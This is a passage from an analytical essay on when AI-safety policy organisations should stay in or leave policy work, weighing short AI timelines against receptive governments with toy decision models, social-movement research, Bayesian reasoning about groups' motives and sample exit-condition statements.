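After the meeting, Carter and three Senate staff members stayed behind to draft a bill. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators in about three to four weeks. The resulting Nunn-Lugar programme gave former Soviet states money and expertise to dismantle weapons and secure nuclear material. By 2013 it had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

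The story fits Kingdon's theory well. The Soviet collapse drew attention to the problem, Carter's group had a proposal, and two respected senators from different parties wanted to act. But it supports acting quickly more than it supports waiting. The foundations paid for the work because they saw the threat coming, and the senators and their staff were already designing a similar scheme, so Congress might have passed something like it without the report. The programme also spent public money abroad, whereas AI regulation would restrict a powerful American industry. Open Philanthropy offered the story only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve, and did not suggest that AI risk resembles loose nuclear weapons.

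The same post shows that AI policy was far from having a comparable proposal in 2020. Open Philanthropy did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation had no concrete list of policy goals, and much of its money in this area went to research, training and advice. If a leading funder was this unsure two years before ChatGPT, advocates probably entered the 2023 window with too few proposals ready. A quiet period gives them time to write more.

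A proposal can arrive too late, as one did in Irish health policy. *Developing recommendations to improve the quality of diabetes care in Ireland* describes an expert group that believed it had an overdue chance to modernise diabetes services. By the time the group agreed on its recommendations, a recession was shrinking health budgets and the health service had stopped recruiting. One participant thought more of the plan could have gone ahead a few years earlier.

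Preparation does not guarantee success either. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change in Myanmar policy, suggests that windows may be harder to use than the well-known successes imply.

### How movements survive hostile periods

A group that steps back may no longer exist when interest returns. ANU's *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements* explains *abeyance*, sociologists' term for how a movement keeps itself going while politics is unreceptive. The movement mostly disappears from public view, but a few organisations, often held together by close friendships, preserve its ideas and contacts.

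The American sociologist Verta Taylor developed this idea in a 1989 study of the National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for women's right to vote and carried on after most of the movement had dispersed. The party had 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952, of whom only 200 were active. The media denounced feminism, and their commitment left members isolated. Yet they played a crucial part in creating President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and in adding sex to the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Four of the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women, which led much of the next wave of feminism, belonged to the party.

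Taylor's case shows that a very small group can keep a cause alive with few resources. It is weaker support for standing down, because the party never stopped asking Congress for an Equal Rights Amendment. The party became small largely because members left, although its leaders also preferred a small vanguard to a mass membership. The hostile period Taylor studied ran from 1945 into the 1960s, and advocates who expect transformative AI within five years would need interest to return much sooner. For them, the main lesson is that some organisation has to keep its experienced people.

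### Whether waiting keeps the window shut

Waiting for a policy window makes sense only if it will open without the people who are waiting, and sometimes it will not. For example, the British government took up the decline of bees and other pollinators during a window that Rose and colleagues attribute partly to sustained public pressure. Traci Sawyers and David Meyer, whose work ANU summarises, found that American women's groups did worse on policy because they turned away from politics in a hostile period. Sawyers and Meyer thought different choices could have led to successful campaigns.

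Leicht prefers institutions, but they may not last on their own. Feminists in Australia won offices inside government to look after women's interests, but these could not survive once the movement outside was no longer visible. An AI safety institute might likewise need outside supporters who are willing to protest when a government tries to cut it. Kingdon also observed that windows close when people think an issue is going nowhere, and that belief can be self-fulfilling. If every advocate leaves because of it, officials will reasonably conclude that the issue is going nowhere.

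A hostile government can help a movement grow. David Meyer's *Protest and Political Opportunities* (2004) separates the chance to recruit supporters from the chance to change policy. American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached the widest audiences when government policy looked most belligerent and they could not influence it from inside. Visible protest was least likely when a president welcomed activists and embraced their aims. Growth under hostile governments did not bring new policy, and such movements mostly used what influence they had to stop things from getting worse. Protest against the Vietnam War similarly led Congress to vote more often on whether to continue the war, but Congress did not vote to end it.

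The broader claim that movements depend on political openings has mixed support. Meyer describes a project in which Jeff Goodwin had a team of scholars review a hundred books on different movements. They found at least one of four standard kinds of opening, such as divisions within the elite or allies in power, in only 59 of them. At least a third of the cases where openings mattered involved shrinking access to the political system. The figures are rough because the reviewers often interpreted the categories differently and the sample included cultural movements such as hip-hop.

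Meyer suggests thinking of a movement as a coalition. Some members respond to opportunities, while others press the same claim whatever the circumstances and are sometimes in the right place by luck. A think tank whose influence depends on access to officials can do little when those officials stop listening, but a protest group may find recruits most easily then. So the think tank can sensibly step back as long as the protest group carries on. But it usually cannot ensure that the protest group will do so, and if every group leaves the work to the others, the next opportunity may not come.

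## When each reason implies staying and when it implies leaving

When governments stop listening, a group's reason for doing policy work does not by itself determine whether it should stay or leave. A group that does the work because time is short still has that reason to stay, but a short timeline also lowers the value of anything that takes years, including most legislation. If the group was there because governments were receptive, it has lost that reason to stay, but it has no reason to leave unless it has something better to do.

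### A small model

Suppose an organisation can spend the next few years pushing for policy, doing technical safety research, or saving its effort for a later political opening. The value of each option is the good it would do if it succeeded, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds before dangerous AI arrives. The organisation should stay in policy as long as pushing now has the largest value, so its exit condition is met when another option becomes more valuable.

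All the numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. After allowing for the chance of losing politically, pushing for policy is worth 2.0 when governments are receptive and 0.4 when they are not. Research is worth 3.0 if researchers finish it in time and nothing otherwise. The initial assumptions are that laws take effect soon enough to matter and that no other political opening will come, so waiting is worth nothing.

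Now suppose governments lose interest and the value of policy work falls by four-fifths, to 0.4. If timelines are short and research has only a 0.1 chance of finishing in time, research is worth 0.3, so the organisation stays in policy despite this loss. If timelines are longer and the chance is 0.5, research is worth 1.5 and the organisation leaves. It should switch once the chance rises above about 0.13.

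So far the simple view is right about short timelines but wrong about political openings. An organisation may have gone into policy only because officials were receptive. If it also thinks research has a 0.1 chance of finishing in time, it should stay after the officials lose interest, because research would be worse than policy work.

The last two rows of this table each change one of the starting assumptions.

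| Situation | Policy now | Research | Waiting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive government, short timeline | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | Policy |
| Receptive government, longer timeline | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | Policy |
| Unreceptive government, short timeline | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | Policy |
| Unreceptive government, longer timeline | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | Research |
| Unreceptive government, short timeline, slow laws | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0 | Research |
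| Unreceptive government, short timeline, 0.5 chance of a new opening | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Waiting |

### When laws would come too late

Suppose laws take so long that policy work has only a 0.3 chance of taking effect in time. This lowers the value of policy work under an unreceptive government from 0.4 to 0.12. Research is still worth 0.3, so an organisation with short timelines should leave policy too. It should stay only if policy work has a better than 0.75 chance of taking effect in time.

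A shorter timeline favours whichever option is faster. Suppose dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year. A two-year project then has an 81 percent chance of finishing before it arrives, and an eight-year project has a 43 percent chance. If the yearly chance doubles to 20 percent, these figures fall to 64 and 17 percent, so the two-year project loses about a fifth of its value and the eight-year project about three-fifths. If policy takes two years and research takes eight, a shorter timeline is therefore a reason to stay in policy. But if a treaty would take eight years and improving one company's safety measures would take two, it is a reason to leave.

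Congress legislates slowly even when it is interested. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A law may also take effect long after it passes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the government block dangerous models, would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, which could be too late for anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

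The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the first bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed by 16 months many of the later duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who criticizes the Act as too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU only gained time. These duties matter less to groups worried about catastrophe than the Act's rules for general-purpose models do, but anyone who relied on the original date would have been wrong by more than a year.

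Some policy work gets results much faster. President Biden signed his executive order on AI eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Stopping a harmful bill can also have an immediate effect. An organisation with a very short timeline should therefore consider executive action and defensive lobbying before it concludes that policy is too slow. However, executive action is easy to undo, and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months.

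Alex Lintz applied this kind of reasoning to both policy and research in *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025). The post appeared on 28 January, eight days after Trump's inauguration, and urged people working on AI risk to rethink their plans. Lintz wrote that nearly all acquaintances who had expected longer timelines now leaned towards less than five years, and that plans needing several years of work "should be heavily discounted". For example, Lintz became slightly less hopeful about controls on AI chip exports, partly because the controls might not have time to hold China back before AGI.

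Short timelines led Lintz to recommend some work that can count as policy work and some that usually means leaving policy. Lintz recommended much more public communication, including media work, demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour and building a mass movement. This is policy work when it aims to change what governments do. Lintz also advised people to take jobs at the leading AI companies, and a policy analyst who takes a safety job at one has usually left policy. Lintz expected these companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer, which would make it hard for outsiders to contribute to safety research. With little time left, the companies would also have more influence over the outcome, so even a small change in their culture could matter.

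One reader doubted that companies were holding models back for longer, and thought the delays had so far stayed the same or shortened. Another hoped the leading companies would agree to share any AI capable of improving itself and spend a year on alignment before letting it improve itself. A third replied that this relied on the organisations that had done most to create the danger. This reader preferred to lobby the American and British governments to shut the companies down, but admitted there was very little hope of that working. The second and third readers disagreed about whether companies or governments were more likely to act, and a better estimate of when AGI will arrive would not settle that.

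### When another opening may come in time

Waiting has some value if a better opening might come before the deadline. If the chance of one is 0.5, and policy work would again be worth 2.0 when it came, waiting is worth 1.0, more than twice the value of pushing an unreceptive government now. With these values, waiting is better than pushing whenever the chance of a new opening is above 0.2. Leicht's advice to advocates who thought 2023 was their only chance fits the case where the chance of a new opening is close to zero.

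Estimates from the time suggest that 0.2 was not a hard threshold to meet in 2025. Lintz gave the Democrats a 50 percent chance of winning the presidency in 2028. *Timelines to what?*, a later post from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), draws on the views of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028 at about 25 percent. If the two are independent, there was about a 38 percent chance that a Democratic president would take office before full automation, which makes waiting worth about 0.75. This figure is rough, because the estimates come from different years and a Democratic president might not be receptive. Still, even someone with fairly short timelines could have had a good reason to wait.

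Interest in fact returned sooner, and under the same president. By September 2026, about twenty months after Trump took office, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This rules out the view that no opening could come in time, though we can't infer from a single outcome what odds were reasonable beforehand.

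However, a value of 1.0 exaggerates the advantage of waiting, because a group that pushes now may still be there at the next opening. Suppose pushing now would use up half of the group's strength at that opening. Pushing is then worth 0.4 plus half of 1.0, or 0.9, nearly as much as waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better only if pushing now would use up more than two-fifths of the group's later strength. A group that made enemies in every campaign might lose that much, but one that mostly briefed congressional staff and drafted proposals probably would not.

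Slow legislation also makes waiting less attractive. Suppose policy work that starts now has a 0.3 chance of paying off in time, and work that starts at the next opening has a 0.2 chance. Pushing now is then worth 0.12 and waiting 0.2, so research, at 0.3, is the best option. If AI is close enough and legislation is slow enough, an organisation has little reason to keep lobbying for a new law or to save resources to lobby later.

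### What else the simple view assumes

A short timeline is a good reason to stay in policy only if several other things are true:

- Policy work would pay off soon enough to do more good than the alternatives.
- No better opening is likely in time, or the group can push now and still make good use of it.
- Unfinished research is worth very little.
- Pushing an unreceptive government does not do more harm than good.

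Losing a political opening is a good reason to leave only if the group has something better to do. The gain also has to outweigh what the group would lose by leaving and, perhaps, by coming back.

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could be useful, because people could later direct capable AI systems to continue it. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Giving unfinished research some value in the model could easily reverse the decision to stay. Research with a 0.1 chance of finishing becomes a better choice than policy if unfinished research is worth just 0.12, or 4 percent of the value of finished research. But a failed policy campaign can also leave something useful behind, such as a draft bill or experienced staff, so a fair comparison would give it some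 value too.

The difficulty of leaving and returning matters because political conditions can change again. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that faces an unpredictable price for its product and must pay to enter or leave its market. The firm should wait to enter until the price is some way above its costs, and wait to leave until the price is some way below its running costs. At prices between these two points, a firm already in the market should stay and an identical firm outside it should not enter. Dixit found that this range was significant even when the costs of entry and exit were small. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, explains that waiting is valuable because time brings more information, so a great deal of inertia can be the best policy.

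Policy organisations face a similar problem, because contacts in a legislature take time to build and may be lost when staff move on. In the spring of 2025, an organisation could therefore have been right to keep an existing Washington office even if research looked slightly better and opening a new office would have been a mistake. This reason to stay is weaker when timelines are short. A policy group that expects transformative AI in three years has little time to use the contacts it has kept, whereas the firm in Dixit's model can benefit from its position for as long as it stays in the market.

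The model also treats the arrival of dangerous AI as a single deadline, while a real forecast covers a range of dates. Lintz argued that even a 30 percent chance of AGI within four years could make that possibility the top priority, because the early scenarios come first and preparing for them often does little harm if AI arrives later.

*Timelines to what?* shows how much the choice of dates matters, using the example of someone deciding whether to start a policy job in January 2027 or take a two-year master's degree first. The degree would make them 40 percent more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two choices are equal, because five years of work at 140 percent effectiveness equals seven years of ordinary work. The post then weights the years by the importance of the decisions people will make about AI in them. Based on Greenblatt's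 rough estimates, 15 percent of the importance falls before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. With these weights, the degree is the better choice.

However, one person's work may matter more if the important decisions come early, when fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and politicians to focus on. The post includes a guess that work before 2029 counts three times as much as work in the following eight years, and work after 2036 only a third as much. With these multipliers, the period before 2029 has about 44 percent of the total weight, so taking the job immediately is better. According to the post, the multipliers may be completely wrong.

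A policy group considering sitting out a hostile administration faces a similar choice, since it would give up the years before 2029 to be stronger afterwards. But the example assumes that work is equally effective in every year. If a hostile government cut the value of work before 2029 to a fifth, as in the model, and later governments were receptive, preparing first would again be better. The group therefore has to estimate both how much hostility reduces the value of its work and when the important decisions will come.

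The best dates to plan for may also depend on what an organisation can offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Leaving aside how likely each date is, an organisation should therefore focus on 2027 only if it could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50 percent more in that case than in the 2035 case.

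Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet this condition. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a short time. According to the note, supporting politicians in junior offices makes more sense if AI is one or two decades away, while detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if it is close. So two organisations with the same timeline could reasonably make different decisions, and an organisation could drop one kind of policy work as too slow while expanding another.

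### When an organisation has both reasons

Many organisations gave both short timelines and receptive governments as reasons for moving into policy. If one reason disappears, the right response depends on whether the other would have been enough by itself.

The basic model describes an organisation for which either reason is enough to stay in policy work. Policy is better than research if governments are receptive or if timelines are short, so the organisation should leave only if both governments lose interest and timelines lengthen.

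Now suppose the organisation has the same views about timelines and politics but thinks finished research would be worth 5.0 instead of 3.0. Research is then worth 0.5 on a short timeline and 2.5 on a longer one. If governments lose interest, research is worth more than policy work, by 0.5 to 0.4. If governments stay receptive but timelines lengthen, research is again worth more, by 2.5 to 2.0. The organisation should therefore leave policy work when either reason disappears.

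Changing the numbers in other ways gives examples of organisations that depend on only one reason. The table again assumes that laws take effect quickly and that no new opening will come.

| What the choice depends on | Change to the basic numbers | If governments lose interest but time is short | If timelines lengthen but governments stay receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reason is enough | None | Stay | Stay |
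| Both reasons are needed | Finished research is worth 5.0 | Leave | Leave |
| Short timelines only | Finished research is worth 5.0, and policy with an unreceptive government is worth 1.0 | Stay | Leave |
| Receptive governments only | Research has a 0.2 chance on a short timeline | Leave | Stay |

The simple view fits only the organisations in the last two rows. The differences between the rows can also be small. When governments lose interest, the organisation should leave if its research has a 0.2 chance of finishing in time, but stay if the chance is 0.1. Few organisations could estimate this chance so precisely, and colleagues who agree about everything else could easily disagree about whether to leave.

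An organisation's public explanation may not show which case applies. MIRI, for example, attributed its move to "a combination of recent developments", which could mean that it needed both reasons to justify the move, or that either would have been enough and the other strengthened the case.

An organisation can work out its position by asking whether it would continue if officials stopped taking its calls but its timeline stayed the same. It can then ask whether it would continue if officials remained keen but AGI turned out to be twenty years away. It is better to answer both questions before either change happens, because afterwards staff whose jobs depend on the answer may find reasons to stay.

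### Leaving policy or changing how to do it

An organisation leaves policy when it stops trying to influence government decisions, either directly or through public opinion. It can make large changes without leaving. It can move its campaign from one decision-making body to another, such as from Congress to state legislatures (a *venue shift*), present the same or a similar aim in terms that suit those now in power (*reframing*), or do less policy work.

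In the model, the value of policy work under an unreceptive government should be that of the best policy option still available, which may not be the existing campaign. Suppose lobbying Congress is worth 0.4, research 1.5, and a campaign in the states 1.6. The organisation should stop lobbying Congress but stay in policy. If it compared research only with its existing campaign, it would leave policy by mistake.

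Much of Lintz's advice was about this kind of change. Lintz expected less from national legislation modelled on California's SB 1047, from work with the EU and the UK, and from international agreements not designed with Trump in mind. But Lintz recommended getting to know people in the new administration, or working for it, and writing proposals that suited Trump's supporters or influential members of Congress. On communication, Lintz wrote that "Fox News is the new New York Times". Lintz also thought Trump might be better placed than a Democrat to negotiate a binding treaty with China.

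Changing audiences has its own risks. Lintz gave the Democrats a 70 percent chance of winning back the House in 2026, and warned advocates not to alienate the left while courting the right. Lintz was unsure how to do this, but suggested that some people could work for near-term change while others worked on longer-term goals. Dividing the work this way is easier for a field with many organisations than for one group, since a group that presents itself as a natural ally of each party in turn may lose the trust of both.

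Reframing can also change the aim. A group that argued for safety tests to prevent loss of control might now argue for the same tests to protect national security, which changes only its message. If it instead drops the tests and asks for faster construction of American data centres, it has left AI safety policy, even though it still works in Washington.

A smaller policy programme can be better than staying at full strength or leaving. Suppose the first half of an organisation's effort with an unreceptive government is worth 0.3, because it covers the most important offices, and the second half adds only 0.1. Suppose also that research would be worth 0.3 with all of the organisation's effort and 0.15 with half. Splitting the effort evenly is then worth 0.45, compared with 0.4 for policy alone and 0.3 for research alone. The organisation should halve its policy work, even though policy would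 be the better choice if it could do only one.

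## What an organisation's conduct can show about its reasons

A group's decision to stay in policy in 2025 is fairly weak evidence that it was there because time was short. The same is true of leaving as evidence that a group was there because officials had been receptive. A group with either reason could sensibly have stayed or left, and its conduct also depends on much besides its reasons. Conduct is better evidence if we work out what each reason would lead a group to do before looking at what any group did.

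### What each reason predicts

These predictions are for a group that has only one of the two reasons and whose timeline does not change.

| | Governments lose interest: timeline reason | Governments lose interest: opportunity reason | Interest returns: timeline reason | Interest returns: opportunity reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Policy keeps its share | Money moves to research or reserves | Policy's share changes little | Policy's share rises within months |
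| Staff | The group replaces policy staff who leave | The group stops hiring lobbyists and keeps a small core | Hiring depends on new donations | The group hires lobbyists again |
| Demands | The same demand, or whatever could take effect soonest | Smaller requests, or ones officials already like | The same demand | Larger demands |
| Venue | Wherever a decision could come soonest | Wherever officials are most receptive | Wherever a decision could come soonest | Back to the body that has reopened |

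A group driven by short timelines should change little when political interest returns, because it has already put nearly everything it can spare into policy. It can grow if donors give more, but it has little left to move from other work.

Budget shares and hiring best distinguish the two reasons. A change of venue is much weaker evidence. In 2025 a group in a hurry and a group looking for receptive officials could both have moved from Congress to a state legislature, since the states were quicker and more receptive. Softer language is also ambiguous, because a group that thinks it has three years left may say whatever gets a law passed.

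The return of officials' interest in 2026 is a worse test of an organisation's reasons, because timelines shortened that year too. A group that cut its policy work in the spring of 2025 and expanded it again when officials took an interest, before its own forecasts had changed, would be better evidence.

Even a perfect record of 2025 could not distinguish a group that cared only about short timelines from one that would stay in policy work for either short timelines or receptive governments. Both would be expected to stay that year. Telling them apart would require a period when timelines lengthened while governments stayed receptive, and there was no clear case of that between 2023 and 2026.

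### How far one decision shifts the odds

We can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a group holds one reason rather than the other once we see its decision. We multiply the earlier odds by how many times more likely the decision would be under the first reason than under the second.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 groups moved into policy, 50 because of short timelines and 50 because of political opportunity, and that outsiders cannot tell the two kinds apart. When governments lose interest, a timeline-driven group has a 0.8 chance of staying and an opportunity-driven group has a 0.5 chance. The second figure is as high as 0.5 because an opportunity-driven group may have nothing better to do, or may find it hard to leave and come back.

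On average, 40 timeline-driven groups and 25 opportunity-driven groups stay, so about 62 percent of the groups that stay (40 of 65) are timeline-driven. Of the 35 groups that leave, 25 are opportunity-driven, or about 71 percent. Leaving is stronger evidence than staying because timeline-driven groups rarely leave, but neither figure is high enough to be confident about any one group.

More evidence helps if it is independent. Staying is 1.6 times as likely under the timeline reason, so an observer would need five independent signs of that strength to be 90 percent sure. A single grant can decide budget, hiring and office space, so those three are not independent.

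A group's earlier documents can easily outweigh its conduct as evidence of its reasons. Suppose a group's 2023 strategy paper makes us 80 percent confident that the group is timeline-driven. If the group then leaves policy in 2025, our confidence should fall only to about 62 percent.

### When money or staff decide

A group that wants to stay in policy may have to leave for lack of money, as the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, did when it closed in 2025. Another may stay because a donor will pay only for lobbying. Suppose that funders decide the outcome in half of all cases, and that in those cases a group has a 0.65 chance of staying whatever its reason. Staying then raises the probability of the timeline reason to only 56 percent, and leaving raises the probability of the opportunity reason to only 61 percent.

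The best way to judge a group's own priorities is to look at how it spends money it can use as it likes, such as reserves and unrestricted gifts. If a group with two years of reserves keeps spending them on lobbying, that is much better evidence of its priorities than lobbying by a group that depends on one annual grant for policy work.

A group may also keep lobbying because that is what its staff can do, since a former congressional aide cannot become an alignment researcher in a few months. New appointments are therefore better evidence of its reasons than the existing team. When a lobbyist resigned in mid-2025, the group had to decide whether to hire another lobbyist, hire a researcher or save the salary.

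### Escalation of commitment

Leaders may also stay with a failing strategy because they chose it. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*, and the best-known evidence is an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. Staw asked business students to act as an executive of a struggling company and give $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. He then told half of them that, five years later, their division had done badly and the other had done well, and told the rest the opposite. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that somebody else had made the first.

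*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports Staw's finding that students who had made the first choice gave their original division 64.8 percent of the new money after bad results and 46.0 percent after good ones. The tendency to give more after bad results was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

If the directors who took groups into policy in 2023 behaved like Staw's students, some opportunity-driven groups stayed in 2025 because their leaders did not want to admit a mistake. Suppose escalation kept 30 percent of would-be leavers from leaving, whatever their original reason. Staying would then raise the probability of the timeline reason to 57 percent instead of 62. Leaving would be just as informative, because escalation would have kept the same share of each kind of group from leaving.

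However, other researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Armstrong and colleagues used his case materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, students put an average of 54 percent of the new money into the original choice after bad results and 55 percent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested a Polish translation of Staw's scenario, also with 365 participants. They gave more to the division that was doing well, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice.

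Two other studies give Staw more support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version of his experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. They found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered replication, found partial support for Staw's study. Escalation probably happens in some settings, but it would be a mistake to assume that it explains every director's decision to stay.

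Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students did not have enough information to work out which division was the better investment, so giving more to the struggling one was not clearly an error. A policy group that carries on after a bad year may likewise have good reasons, so its persistence alone does not show that its leaders are defending an old decision.

One way to check for escalation is to compare groups that changed directors after 2023 with groups that did not, since a new director has less of a stake in the original move. Some evidence suggests that changing the decision-maker matters. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists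 a mixed result for Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), who also studied transfers of responsibility.

### Changing forecasts, open doors and missing groups

A group may have changed its timeline estimate in the same months that the politics changed. Kokotajlo added a year to his median timeline in February 2025, so a group that shared his view and left policy that March had a small timeline reason to leave as well as a political one. Comparing each group's own estimates from before and after the political reversal, and excluding groups whose estimates changed a lot, would address this problem. A staff poll, like the one MIRI ran in 2023, is better for this than a director's public prediction.

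The political opening also closed much further for some groups than for others. A group that advised the White House lost most of its audience, while one that worked in Sacramento lost much less. If the second group carried on, we learn almost nothing about its reasons, because it still had its opportunity. Researchers could record where each group directed its work in 2024, test only the groups whose main audience stopped listening, and use the rest for comparison. If the comparison groups cut their policy budgets just as much, something other than politics in Washington was probably responsible, such as a fall in donations across the field.

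Public statements of reasons are unreliable because groups write them for an audience. Donors may respond to urgency, while officials may prefer to hear that a sensible bill has a good chance of passing. For example, MIRI's staff poll is better evidence of how much time its researchers thought they had than the urgent language of its communications strategy. Statements deserve more weight if they predate the reversal or could have lost the group money or access.

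Finally, researchers can easily overlook groups that failed. In the example with 100 groups, 35 left policy. If 20 of those closed and disappeared from the records, an observer would find 65 of the remaining 80 still in policy and conclude that 81 percent had stayed, when only 65 percent had. The 62 percent inference about any one group that stayed would not change, but the field would look more committed than it was. To avoid this, researchers should start from a list of the groups that existed in December 2024 and find out what happened to each one.

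### Opportunity and threat in social movements

Sociologists have a similar problem when they try to explain why people protest. *Threat (and Opportunity)* (Goldstone and Tilly, 2001) treats threat and opportunity as separate causes. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida, 2019) defines an opportunity as a chance to gain something new by acting together, and a threat as the prospect that things will get worse unless people act. In these terms, a receptive government is an opportunity and a short timeline is a threat.

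Charles Tilly proposed in 1978 that a given amount of threat produces more collective action than the same amount of opportunity. Later researchers connected this to the psychological theory that people care more about avoiding losses than making gains. If Tilly was right, timeline-driven groups should be harder to discourage, which supports giving them the higher chance of staying in the Bayesian example. But people can already see or feel most of the threats in Almeida's review, such as job losses, polluted water, a stolen election or police violence. Advanced AI is more like climate change, which Almeida also discusses. Almeida thinks slow threats are more likely to produce a movement when activists convince people that a sustained campaign is the best response.

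Opportunity and threat often occur together. Goldstone and Tilly describe South Africa in the 1980s, where black trade unions had become legal and foreign support was growing. At the same time, the government raised rents, watched activists more closely and declared a state of emergency in 1985. Black mobilisation accelerated, and 575 organisations joined together in the United Democratic Front. Almeida cites a study of 11 oil and gas pipelines across 16 developing countries, which found that conflict arose most often where communities faced both a threat and an opportunity, such as a public consultation.

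Even opportunity-driven groups may have reason to stay in policy work under an unreceptive government, because it can threaten laws they want to defend. The 2025 plan to block state AI laws was such a threat, which is another reason not to put their chance of staying much below 0.5.

Threatened groups also need resources to act. In 2006 a bill to treat undocumented immigrants more harshly set off marches in hundreds of American cities. According to Almeida, a study of four low-income Californian cities found that protest lasted much longer where activists already had dense networks. *Opportunity organizations and threat-induced contention*, Almeida's own earlier study of El Salvador from 1962 to 1981, traces how such networks form. Activists built lasting civic organisations while the regime allowed some competition, and those organisations could sustain more disruptive protest after the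 regime turned repressive. An AI policy group could similarly have started because officials were receptive in 2023 and survived 2025 because it had built up staff and savings. Its survival would be stronger evidence of its resources than of its original reason.

The most detailed statistical evidence comes from Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*. They studied the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985, with separate yearly measures of protests, newly founded organisations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights. All three tended to be higher under Democratic presidents, which fits the idea that movements respond to opportunity. But protest fell as the commission's budget grew. Each additional black member of Congress was also associated with about 15 percent less protest, perhaps because activists could work through ordinary politics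 instead.

When the president spoke favourably about civil rights in the State of the Union address, fewer new organisations formed but, in some of the models, there were more protests. Meyer and Minkoff suggest that activists may have seen a policy window that would soon close, and chosen quick protest over the slower work of building an organisation. If so, haste is poor evidence that an organisation is acting on short AI timelines, because a group motivated by political opportunity will also hurry if it expects officials to lose interest.

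These results come from one movement and only 31 yearly observations. They describe the movement as a whole, so they cannot show why any particular group acted. They do suggest that "more active" and "less active" are too crude as measures, and that researchers should track budgets, hiring and demands separately.

### Writing the exit condition in advance

A group could make the test much cleaner by writing down, before anything changes, what would lead it to cut back. A timeline-driven group might write:

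> We do policy work because we think transformative AI has at least a 40 percent chance of arriving within five years, and we do not expect safety research to be ready by then. Every January our researchers will anonymously estimate that chance. If the median is below 20 percent two years in a row, we will move half of our policy budget to research by July. We will not cut policy work just because officials stop answering us.

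An opportunity-driven group might write:

> We lobby Congress because its members are seriously considering rules for advanced AI. If a year passes with no committee hearing on such rules, and fewer than five offices ask for our help in that time, we will keep one lobbyist and save the rest of the lobbying budget. We will rebuild the team when offices from both parties ask for help with a bill. We will not change this plan just because our AI forecasts change.

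Having specific numbers matters more than which numbers they are. The first group starts policy work at 40 percent but leaves only below 20 percent. This gap stops it from switching with every new forecast, much as Dixit's firm stays in a market through moderate losses. The last sentence of each statement is the most useful for the test because it names a change that should make no difference.

Such a statement already gives the group's reason, so the group's later conduct is evidence of whether it meant what it wrote. Suppose a group publishes the second statement, and outsiders think it equally likely that the group means it or that its real reason is timelines. Congress then loses interest for a year. The group has perhaps a 10 percent chance of staying at full strength if it meant the statement, compared with 80 percent if its real reason is timelines. The timeline reason becomes about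 89 percent likely if the group stays at full strength, and the opportunity reason becomes about 82 percent likely if it cuts back.

Some people at AI safety organisations have published something close to an exit condition. Elmore's condition for PauseAI US, that protest and lobbying become impossible, is a real one, but it could not be tested in 2025. The MIRI employee who named major progress on alignment came closer to the first model statement, but did not say how much progress would be enough or what MIRI would then do. A comment from one employee also does not commit the organisation.

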